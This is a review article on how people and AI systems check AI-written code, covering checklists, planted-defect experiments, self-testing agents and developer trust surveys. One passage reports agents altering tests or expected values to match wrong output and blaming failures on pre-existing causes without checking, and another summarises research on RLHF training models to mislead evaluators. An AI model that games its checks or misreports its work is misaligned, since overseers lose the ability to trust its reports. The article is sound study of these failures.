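In theory, a checklist should help because the unticked items remind the reader to keep looking. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, found no satisfaction of search among radiologists who used one. But these radiologists were less accurate overall than those in an earlier experiment who described their search aloud while reading the same images. The checklist group scored 0.68 and the others 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest that describing their own search fits the way radiologists already work, while an imposed list may not. A later experiment, *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2016), used a spoken list so that radiologists wouldn't have to look away from the image, but they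 were still reluctant to report a second abnormality.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to code. A developer who finds a rounding mistake in the billing function may feel that the review has been successful and never check refunds. But developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment still added issues of their own even when they started from a complete list.

### When an AI fills in the list

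Suppose the shop gives its AI reviewer a six-item checklist for the billing function, and the AI ticks every item. The function still adds refunds to the bill instead of subtracting them. It also stops counting at the start of the month's last day, so it leaves out anything bought on the 31st.

| Item | AI's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the function do what the request asked? | Yes | Yes (the request didn't mention refunds) |
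| 2. Does it cover the whole month? | Yes | No |
| 3. Does it work for a customer with no purchases? | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Is the total exact to the cent? | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Does it leave the shop's records unchanged? | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Does it have a passing test? | Yes | Yes |

The tick for item 2 is wrong. A colleague who relies on it and approves the function makes a commission error. If the AI had left an empty review and the colleague had missed the same defect, that would have been an omission error. A checklist can therefore turn some omission errors into commission errors. This may be an improvement because, unlike with an empty review, the colleague can test the claim that the function covers the whole month.

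The refund defect would still lead to an omission error, because no item covers it. A better AI would answer "no" to item 2 and the coding agent would correct the dates, but the list would then have six accurate ticks for a function that still overcharges customers. A colleague who rechecked all six items would miss the defect too. To catch it, someone has to notice that the list is missing an item.

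AI reviewers may be particularly bad at noticing what is missing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. In these reviews, 24.6% of the human comments were about missing content, compared with 5.4% of the AI comments. Formatting accounted for 19.0% of the AI comments and 2.8% of the human comments.

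The researchers also gave three AI reviewers the same changes and access to the whole project, then counted how many of 1,912 concerns from human reviewers each AI reproduced. The best reproduced 3.9%. The scoring was strict and gave no credit for valid concerns that the humans hadn't raised, so this figure doesn't measure how useful the AI reviews were overall. Instruction files also differ from code because nobody can run a test to find out whether a rule should be there.

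No published experiment seems to have tested how human code reviewers respond to a checklist filled in by an AI, so it is unknown whether the ticks would make them check less or the specific claims would make them check more. Perhaps the closest evidence comes from *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues, 2007), in which 16 readers examined chest X-rays with simulated computer prompts that always pointed correctly to the added nodule. Readers reported more of the nodules than in an earlier experiment without prompts (49 compared with 43), but adding a nodule still lowered their accuracy on other abnormalities from 0.68 to 0.65.

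So even perfect help with one kind of problem didn't stop readers from missing others. But people might respond differently to ticks, because ticks mark things that are supposedly fine, whereas the prompts marked things that were wrong.

### Ticks and evidence

An AI can answer "yes" to all six items without doing any work, and the colleague can't tell from the tick whether it did any. An item can instead be written so that someone can check the answer. For example, the item about whether the function covers the whole month could be replaced with "Give the earliest and latest purchase times that the function counts." If the answer is midnight at the start of the 1st and midnight at the start of the 31st, the colleague can see without reading the code that the function misses the rest of the 31st.

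A checklist item that asks for evidence can also reveal a defect that the checklist's author didn't anticipate. For example, "List every kind of entry in the customer's records and what each should do to the total" doesn't mention refunds, but an AI has to find out that they exist to answer it properly. "Name an input that would break this function" might also work, because it makes the AI look for a failure instead of confirming a success.

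An AI could satisfy the last of these items with a trivial answer, such as a purchase with no price, or invent a problem just to report something. It could also cite code that doesn't support its answer, like the false assurances in Liu and Gao's experiments. Evidence that the colleague can reproduce, such as the bill for a named customer, is safer than a citation. Checking six answers also takes longer than glancing at six ticks, and if the colleague doesn't check them, the answers may be no more useful than the ticks.

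There is little direct evidence on whether checklist items that require reviewers to supply evidence work better than tick boxes. The two main code-review experiments used tick boxes, so their disappointing results may not apply to items that require evidence. The nearest tested alternative is reading with a scenario, since it also makes the reviewer produce something, and its results are mixed.

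### Frameworks for reviewing AI-written code

Several frameworks published in 2026 try to make the review of AI-written code more systematic. *AIRA* (2026) is an inspection list on which each check is marked pass, fail or unknown. "Unknown" is for anything that reviewers can't determine without running the code or learning more about its context. According to the instructions, it "does not mean safe", and for the most important checks reviewers should treat it as a failure until someone has tested the code by hand. This is a sensible improvement on a yes-or-no list, because an AI that can't tell whether an item is satisfied doesn't have to guess. An "unknown" option wouldn't have helped with refunds, though, unless an item on the list had covered them.

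AIRA's developers tested it by scanning code. Their strictest comparison covered 1,910 files from 135 projects attributed to AI and 279 human-written ones. This comparison can show whether the problems on the checklist are more common in AI-written code, but not whether reviewers who use the checklist find more defects.

JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a different kind of tool, one that shows reviewers signs of risk and confidence for each part of a change. JetBrains, which makes programming software, developed the framework with researchers at Lund University in Sweden. They argue that AI-written code looks equally confident throughout, so reviewers can't tell which parts deserve attention. The framework is based on design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 software professionals. This is reasonable evidence of what developers want, but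 it doesn't show whether the signals would help them find defects. Wrong signals could draw their attention away from the parts that need it.

Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, comes closest to testing whether a structured review finds more problems than an unstructured one, although the reviewers were AI models. In Kwon's protocol, a model examines code for problems in design, security, interfaces and maintainability, then challenges its own findings. The initial test used five files in which a human quality tester had already recorded eight problems. The structured review fully identified two of them, and an unstructured prompt of similar length identified none.

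That advantage didn't last when Kwon repeated the comparison in separate sessions, with scoring that hid which method had produced each review. The structured reviews scored 6 hits out of 24 and the unstructured ones 5. In a further preregistered test of 184 runs, the choice of model mattered more than the protocol, which did no better than a one-sentence prompt. These results are more credible because Kwon designed the protocol and they count against it. Braz and colleagues similarly found that people did about as well with a short instruction as with a full checklist.

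In the initial test, the structured and unstructured reviews missed the same three problems, all in a document of instructions for an agent. One was that the document seemed to break off mid-section.

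## Checks that could not have revealed the defect

Developers who approve wrong code have often checked it first, perhaps by running it, trying an example or asking an AI to review it. But a check doesn't help if its result would have been the same with or without the defect. Take the shop's billing function, with its invented 4% chance of a defect. If the code passes a check that had an even chance of revealing the defect, the risk falls to about 2%. If it passes a check that could not have revealed the defect, the risk is still 4%, however long the check took, though the developer may feel just as reassured.

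### An agent with planted defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded how 36 people checked a coding agent's work. By their own rating, 6 were beginners in Python, 23 were intermediate and 7 were advanced. Each person did six short tasks, each for one function a gym might need, such as one that totals members' charges. Participants had a written brief with all the requirements, and they could edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. Before handing in a function, they had to get it through automated checks. The researchers told them these checks covered only basic functionality.

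The researchers also controlled the agent's initial code. Each participant did two rounds of three tasks, with new tasks in the second round. In each round, the code for one task was correct. The code for another had a *silent defect*, meaning that it passed the automated checks but broke a requirement. The code for the third failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out before starting the second round.

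One person didn't work on their last silent-defect task, which left 71. Participants fixed 28 of these defects (39%).

| Task | Silent defect | What exposes it | Fixed | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | The same tag with different capitals | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
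| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request listed later | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed reading, not the latest | Readings out of order | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | A class that starts as another ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

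The gym's billing function has the same defect that the shop's developer introduced with a hasty repair. It skips refunds, which made the shop customer's bill $65 instead of $40. A participant's test with a cancelled charge would pass, because the function correctly ignores the charge. But if the participant tests a $25 charge with a $25 refund, the function returns $25 when the total should be zero. Both tests take about the same effort to write, but only the one with the refund can expose the defect.

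The test with the cancelled charge might even run the faulty line, if the code handles cancellations and refunds together. Programmers often judge tests by coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run, but that would be misleading here. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) warns that coverage measured on buggy code doesn't necessarily indicate whether the tests will catch the bug.

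### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got with each silent defect.

| | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required test | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a real risk of the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
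| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 | 28 |

(The last row includes two defects that participants fixed without first checking a specific risk, at least one of them by reading and editing the code.)

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant had no evidence that could have revealed the defect. Participants relied on the required test alone in only 6 of these tasks. In 23, their extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example in the brief or telling the agent to check its work. In the other 5, they tested for a sensible risk unrelated to the defect, as with the cancelled charge. In the remaining 9 misses, participants misread evidence on the screen in 5 tasks, and recognized the defect but failed to fix it in 4.

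One participant who did better noticed that the supplied example never tested whether capital letters mattered, tried it, and saw the function fail. Another ran the tests and the required check, and when both passed, "assumed the solution was correct."

Classifying a check as generic or relevant takes judgment. The researchers knew where each defect was when they classified the checks, and two of them agreed on 75% of a sample of the underlying codes. Participants who read the code carefully but silently would also have left little trace. But the main result, that participants did some extra checking in 92% of the tasks and fixed the defect in 39%, doesn't depend much on these judgments.

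The 39% depends on which defects the researchers planted, so it isn't an estimate of how many silent defects developers catch at work. Six tasks like Billing would have given a figure near 75%, and six like Conflicts would have given one near 8%. The participants were mostly intermediate programmers working on single functions that took minutes, and one said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. Developers on a real project may care more, but they have far more code to search. Their brief may also be incomplete. The shop's request, unlike the gym's brief, didn't mention refunds.

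### Confidence, time and skill

Participants rated how confident they were that each solution met all the requirements. For 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed (79%), they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect than when they missed it (4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second). A team lead who asks developers how sure they are before a merge will therefore learn very little about whether they missed a silent defect.

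In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) had 86 Python programmers judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true at that point, for example that a total is never negative. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, but were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations didn't help overall. A developer who has an AI write the checks still has to judge whether the checks are right, and people seem to be bad at that too.

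In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, it was more useful to ask participants how thoroughly they had checked. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average for the silent defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings were less useful for comparing people, because someone who always claims to be thorough may not be. Finding a defect might also make people feel they had been thorough, in which case the rating would not work as a warning beforehand.

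The same problem affects the figures for time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But anyone who found a defect then had to fix it and test the result, so some of the extra five minutes came after the discovery. Longer checking also isn't enough, since participants spent more time on Conflicts (8.7 minutes) than on Billing (6.1) but did much worse on Conflicts. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably predict who would catch a defect.

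Skill made a clearer difference. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is consistent with people needing to know what could go wrong before they can test for it. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

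People who often delegate work to AI agents were not detectably better or worse at catching the defects than people who rarely do. A sample of 36 could easily miss a modest effect in either direction. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that developers will learn to check agents' work just by using agents a lot.

### After something goes wrong

Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after they had seen their first results. They got better at interpreting the evidence they found. In the first round, they failed to recognize the defect in 4 of the 15 tasks where their evidence revealed it, compared with 1 of 20 in the second. More of their checks also addressed a real risk, although that increase could be due to chance. They didn't check more often, since they had already made extra checks in almost every task.

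Seeing the results may have caused the improvement, but every participant saw them, so there is no comparison group. Practice or suspicion could also explain it. One participant who had failed a task started to think that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully. Suspicion was unusually useful here because the agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks. Confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

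Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure also makes people more careful for a short time, and that one success is enough to undo this. When a silent defect came directly after a task that had failed its checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%), compared with 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between.

All 11 of those tasks came from six people, and their drop to 9% is oddly large. Participants who encountered the silent defect before the visible failure in a round fixed about 39%. If the effect of a warning had only worn off, the six should have returned to about that level. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people more trusting than they were at first. But it seems at least as likely that these six were worse at finding such defects, or that the order of their tasks put them at a disadvantage.

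### Asking the agent to check

Several participants had the agent do the checking. One pasted in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. Such requests produce a lot of visible work but not necessarily an independent test. An agent can get the expected result wrong even without copying it from the code. If it treats a refunded charge as a cancelled one, it will probably write a test that expects refunds to be ignored, and code that ignores them will pass. The experiments on self-review showed that models can catch some of their own mistakes, but they are least likely to catch one that comes from misreading the task.

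*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines how AI agents' checks of their own code fail. The agents wrote programs for finite element analysis, which predicts how an object responds to forces by dividing it into small pieces, and they could run and test their code before submitting it. The researchers had AI judges review the records of 249 submissions that turned out to be wrong.

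In 73% of these, the agent's tests left out relevant cases. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested one program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In 70%, the agent relied on general properties that wrong code can also have, which is much like a participant rerunning the supplied example. In 28.5%, the tests and the code shared the same mistake. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, misunderstood what one property of a material meant and used the same misunderstanding to work out the expected results. Its tests passed, but four of the five independent checks failed. (The categories overlap, and the three judges gave identical labels in only 104 cases, so a fourth model decided the rest. The percentages also can't show how often agents' checks succeed, because all 249 submissions were wrong.)

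Agents also explain away evidence, as people do. In 12% of the wrong submissions, the agent responded to a discrepancy by changing the test or reinterpreting the result. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its own wrong answer. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, 367 stages ended with a test still failing. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. Running the same test on the starting code would have shown whether the failure was already there, but the agent had done this in only 23 of those 321 stages.

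Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found that most tests a model writes from code with real bugs neither reveal the bug nor confirm it, as Charoosaei and colleagues found with artificial bugs. Models from 2025 wrote tests for 318 pieces of buggy Java code, and only 3.0% of the tests revealed the bug. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes* (2026) describes AI-written tests that come close, running the faulty code but leaving out the input needed to expose the bug. One such bug appeared only when a program compared an object with itself, and the model's test never did that.

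A set of tests reveals more defects than a single test, but still misses most of them. On average, Zhao and colleagues' models wrote at least one revealing test for 45 of the 318 pieces of code. The number rose to 73 when the model first described what the code was supposed to do and then wrote the tests from that description alone. Hiding the code during test writing seems to help even if the same model writes both the description and the tests.

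Hamdi and colleagues tried a stronger separation, in which one model wrote the program and another tested it without seeing the source code. With GPT-6 Astra as the programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, 6 of 85 submissions were wrong. They estimate that this pair would get a task right three times in a row 88.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the best agent that tested its own work. But they didn't test Astra or Fable working alone with the ability to run code, and both are stronger than most of the models they did test that way, so it isn't clear how much the separation contributed.

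Asking an AI to check code can still help. In the experiments described in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Claude found all five textbook boundary mistakes in every run, including one that split a list into pages incorrectly. The Conflicts defect is also a boundary mistake, so a good AI reviewer with the brief might well have found what 11 of 12 participants missed. Since Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects and used a controlled agent, their results can't show how well a current agent would have done if asked.

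The developer can also improve the request by supplying the part that the agent may have wrong. If the request is only "Check the code", the agent has to decide what to test and what the answer should be. The developer can make both decisions by asking instead, "Run the function for a member who paid $25 and got $25 back, and show me the total." The developer knows that the total should be zero, so the agent doesn't need to understand refunds.

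### Whether AI-written defects are harder to see

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that AI-written code is especially difficult to review, partly because nothing forces reviewers to understand it. Programmers have to understand code to change it themselves, but a reviewer can accept a passing AI patch while mistakenly believing they understand it. People are poor judges of their own understanding, and Spinellis expects junior programmers to be most at risk. Dissanayake and colleagues' results fit this quite well, since beginners caught the fewest defects but were not correspondingly less confident.

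The other difficulty, Spinellis argues, is that a language model's code looks right even when it is wrong, because the model writes it by repeatedly producing a likely next piece of text. By contrast, people make mistakes for many reasons, such as lapses of attention or overload, and a reviewer who thinks differently may notice them.

*On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) offers some indirect support for this. It found that buggy lines in ten Java projects tended to be less predictable to a statistical model of code than the same lines after programmers had fixed them. If human reviewers also notice when code looks odd, they lose a useful clue when a program writes only predictable code. But wrong code isn't always as predictable as correct code. *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) reports that a language model's measure of how predictable code is can help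 separate correct patches from wrong ones that pass the tests, though a person may not be able to see the difference.

Early AI-written bugs were often implausible. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) sorted the mistakes of three models that are now very old. Many were mistakes that people rarely make, such as calling a function that doesn't exist or writing the same instruction in both branches of a conditional. Ordinary programming tools can catch some of these. In Codex, the strongest of the three, the most common mistake was a missing corner case, which is much harder to see. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, also found visible flaws in AI-written code, including unused parts and leftover debugging, although it was generally simpler than human code. They didn't test whether people find its defects harder to spot.

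*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that a model can become harder to check. RLHF trains a model on human judgments of its answers. For programming, the researchers imitated those judgments by rewarding a small model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. Ten students then had up to ten minutes to judge each program. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs from before this training and 47.9% of those from after it, even though they spent slightly longer on the later ones and wrote slightly more tests. Wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first test a student wrote, while those from after it could pass every test the student wrote.

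The effect may be smaller in practice. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique on the ICLR Blogposts site, points out that the training cut about a third of the programming problems short and limited answer length. This may have pushed the model toward dense code that people find hard to read. The critics didn't repeat the experiment with human judges, so they haven't shown that the effect would disappear.

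Even taken at face value, the experiment doesn't quite support Spinellis. The trained model's programs were less readable than before, so the students had to rely more on tests, and the tests were too simple. The programs fooled people more by passing the tests than by looking right. Something similar could happen without special training, because an agent that keeps revising its code until the tests pass will remove the defects the tests reveal and leave the others. The defects that reach a reviewer would then be hard to see, whatever the style of the code, because the agent would already have removed the easy ones.

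The large differences between Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks also suggest that the type of defect strongly affects whether people catch it. Participants caught 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another, although the same agent supplied all the code. People also make the mistake found in Conflicts, a wrong comparison that treats a class starting at 10:00 as overlapping with one that ends at 10:00.

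A proper test of the plausibility argument would give reviewers similar defects in human-written and AI-written code and compare how many they find in each. None of these experiments did that. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, found that labeling code as written with AI didn't change how 447 Microsoft engineers rated it. But the code was the same under both labels, so this result can't show whether AI's mistakes are harder to see.

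## Whether developers trust AI-written code too much

Most developers who approve wrong AI-written code probably don't think they trust it. Developers tend to tell researchers that they trust AI code less than a colleague's and check it more carefully. Measurements of their behavior give mixed support for this.

### What reviewers say

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 pull requests written mainly by AI. Each person answered matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. When asked how much they trust the code before reviewing it, 64.9% rated AI-authored pull requests lower than human-authored ones, 24.3% rated both the same and 10.9% rated AI-authored ones higher. Most (61.1%) said they require more evidence before approving AI-authored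 pull requests, while 11.3% said they require less.

| Share of respondents | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Start with low or very low trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If a doubt remains: approve and note it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
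| If a doubt remains: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If a doubt remains: block approval until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite part of the code to verify difficult logic | 11.1% | 20.5% |

These are large differences, and years of experience didn't explain them. Respondents also gave sensible reasons. Of the 158 who said AI-authored pull requests were harder to approve, 64 mentioned that the AI lacks knowledge of the project or the business. The shop's billing function has this problem, because its author didn't know how the shop records refunds.

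Respondents used tests more on AI code but were less willing to treat passing tests as a reason to approve it. This makes sense, since an agent's tests can share the mistakes in its code. Respondents' own reasoning has a similar weakness, because a reviewer who works through every critical case they can think of will still approve a billing function that mishandles refunds if they don't think of refunds.

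More respondents said they relied on their own reasoning to approve AI code than human code, but fewer said they verify difficult logic in AI code by simulating it in their heads (46.2%, compared with 56.4% for human code). These answers seem to conflict, perhaps because respondents reason by running or rewriting the code instead. They may also have described a standard that they don't always meet.

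The survey probably exaggerates the differences. The question about human-authored pull requests always came first, with the AI version on the same page, which encourages contrasting answers. People with strong opinions about AI may also have been more likely to respond. But respondents didn't always give stricter answers about AI. Nearly equal shares said that missing or weak tests would make them stop reviewing (47.7% for human code and 46.9% for AI code).

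*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for changes that had already passed their automated tests. Respondents rated how willing they were to accept such a change without further explanation. For refactors, which reorganize code without changing its behavior, 146 rated the AI's version lower than a human's and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. The question about the human version again came first, so the researchers treat the differences as upper bounds. This may be the same survey as Rahman and colleagues' and not independent support, because the sample seems to have been about the same size and the questions had the same format.

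Evidence from actual reviews is mixed on whether developers act on the distrust they report. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for human-written code. This could mean that they scrutinized the AI's code more closely, or just that it needed more fixing. But Duma and colleagues found that humans took part in reviews about equally often for agents' and people's pull requests. If reviewers acted on their distrust, we might expect them to take part more often in reviews of agents' code.

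### Longer looks at the same code

An eye-tracking experiment gives better evidence that an AI label changes what reviewers do. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners from 20 organizations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. Humans had written all the original code before October 2021. In two of each person's four files, the researchers highlighted one or two passages and labeled them as the work of a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI. They rotated the labels so that some people saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it.

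Participants looked longer at code labeled as AI-written. For one 6-line passage that people viewed for about 15 seconds on average, the label added about 5 seconds. For a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The label made little difference for short, simple passages. One participant explained that strange code probably has a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but not if an AI did.

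The researchers also measured how far reviewers' eyes jumped between the points where they rested. Short jumps suggest reading line by line, and long ones suggest skimming. The label had no detectable effect on jump length, so reviewers seem to have scanned the code just as thoroughly as before and spent longer doing it. Jump length is only a rough measure of thoroughness, because it may not change when someone rereads the same lines with a better question in mind.

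The label may also have attracted attention for reasons unrelated to distrust. It came with a highlight and the request that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used this request in their review. Some repeatedly compared the code with the request to check whether the AI had followed it. This is a good way to find places where the AI misread the request, but not to find requirements that the request left out.

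Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many of the faults participants found. They also told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra time was useful. An earlier study they cite found that people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, although this is only a correlation.

Knowing that an AI wrote the code did help in an older experiment, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), in which 28 students checked and repaired buggy code by Copilot. Those who knew also used search features more often, such as jumping to where the code defines a function (4.6 times on average, compared with 2.8), but that difference could be due to chance. The students knew that their job was to find and fix problems, whereas many people who use AI-written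 code aren't looking for any.

### Programmers who ask for the code themselves

The best-known evidence that programmers trust AI too much is a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues. Rahman and colleagues report that 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks, and those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more confident that it was secure. The assistant ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's current coding agent. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it can't show how secure today's AI code is. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) notes that some ways of using the assistant were associated with more secure code even then, and recommends giving the AI more context and rephrasing requests that don't work.

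Later experiments have not clearly repeated the result. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, asked 44 professional Java developers to write code that opened an encrypted connection to a server and code that let a program read a user's Gmail data with the user's permission. Each developer used Copilot for one task and no AI for the other, and the researchers told them their work would be assessed for both security and correctness.

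| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection: working solutions | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Encrypted connection: mean time | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Encrypted connection: outdated or unspecified encryption version | 19 | 18 |
| Gmail access: working solutions | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Gmail access: mean time | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure solutions, both tasks | 0 | 0 |
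| Developers who said that their solution was not secure, both tasks | 8 | 3 |

Copilot made developers faster and more successful, and had no significant effect on the security of their code. Nobody, with or without Copilot, made the program check the server's identity, so an attacker could have impersonated the server. Because no solution was fully secure, the experiment could not have shown that Copilot lowered the share of fully secure solutions. But the rates of individual mistakes were also similar in the two groups.

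Few participants realized that their code was insecure, with or without Copilot. The difference between eight and three points in the same direction as Perry's result, but it could easily be chance. Overconfidence about security seems to be a general problem that AI may or may not make worse. (Mousavi and colleagues counted only those who disagreed that they had solved the task securely, so the rest include people who were unsure.)

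Mousavi and colleagues summarize two other experiments. In one, by Sandoval and colleagues, 58 students with Codex wrote more correct code, with at most 10% more critical security bugs. In the other, by Asare and colleagues, Copilot helped 25 students and professionals write more secure code, but only for the harder of two problems. Together, these experiments don't support a general claim that AI makes programmers write less secure code.

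Insecure ready-made code was also a problem before AI. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes a laboratory study of 54 Android developers. Those who used Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, wrote less secure code than those who used books or official documentation. But the paper also cites research on password storage in which copying and pasting improved security, so the effect of copying depends largely on the quality of the source.

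The stronger evidence of over-reliance in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment is that developers did little to check for security. Only two deliberately mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. One of them asked Copilot to review the finished code for security, received several useful recommendations and submitted the code without acting on them. The researchers later added a one-sentence request to the end of 38 developers' conversations, asking Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices." Copilot then fixed 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption versions and 42% of the missing server checks. Developers could have made the same request in seconds, although Copilot missed several of the flaws in the Gmail task entirely. This version of Copilot used GPT-4o, and a current model would probably catch more.

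Developers may leave security out of their requests because they plan to check for it afterward. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers based on interviews and observed programming sessions, found that using AI shifts engineers' thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it. Engineers then have a lot to catch in review, because the assistants didn't apply security measures by default and produced code that looked workable without them.

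### How scientists check AI code

Many scientists write programs to analyze data or run simulations, often without much training in software. Their mistakes can end up in published results. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 506 accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly of researchers at American universities. Each person described one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided the result was acceptable.

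| Check | Share of accounts that mention it |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other visual result | 16.2% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 2.0% |
| Compared with another AI's answer | 0.4% |

Some of these checks were good. One researcher made two small data files with obvious answers and ran the code on them, a test that can reveal a silent defect. Other researchers only confirmed that the code ran without errors. One described reading the code only after using it, and added, "I guess I am frequently running untested code."

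The low figure for automated tests is a little less worrying than it looks, because some tasks, such as changing the colors in a chart, don't need a test suite, and scientists often skipped formal testing before they had AI. But 28.7% of the same people said they regularly use unit tests, which check small parts of a program, in their research. Many of them apparently either didn't use them on the AI-assisted task they described or didn't think they were worth mentioning.

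Researchers also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. These ratings were almost unrelated to how many kinds of check they reported (a correlation of 0.05) and more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30). A researcher who feels able to judge AI code may therefore just trust the tool. However, the number of checks doesn't measure their quality, so someone with one very good check has reason to be confident.

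*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey to study who feels most productive with AI. The sample was 868 scientists, some of whom didn't use AI. Among those who did, the best predictor of perceived productivity was how many lines of generated code they usually accept at once. Scientists who used testing and code review less also felt somewhat more productive. They may have been right, since accepting code without checking it saves time, at least until something goes wrong. The number of lines explained less than 10% of the variation in perceived productivity, and some people who accept large blocks of code later rewrite them.

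### How both kinds of evidence can be true

Developers can trust AI less than they trust people and still trust it too much. Suppose a reviewer believes that 4% of colleagues' patches and 8% of an agent's patches are wrong. If 17% of the agent's patches are actually wrong, as with the Django patches that passed the ordinary tests, the reviewer trusts the agent too much. If only 4% are wrong, the reviewer is too suspicious and will waste time on unnecessary checks. The survey measured trust but not the quality of the code, so it doesn't show which case applies.

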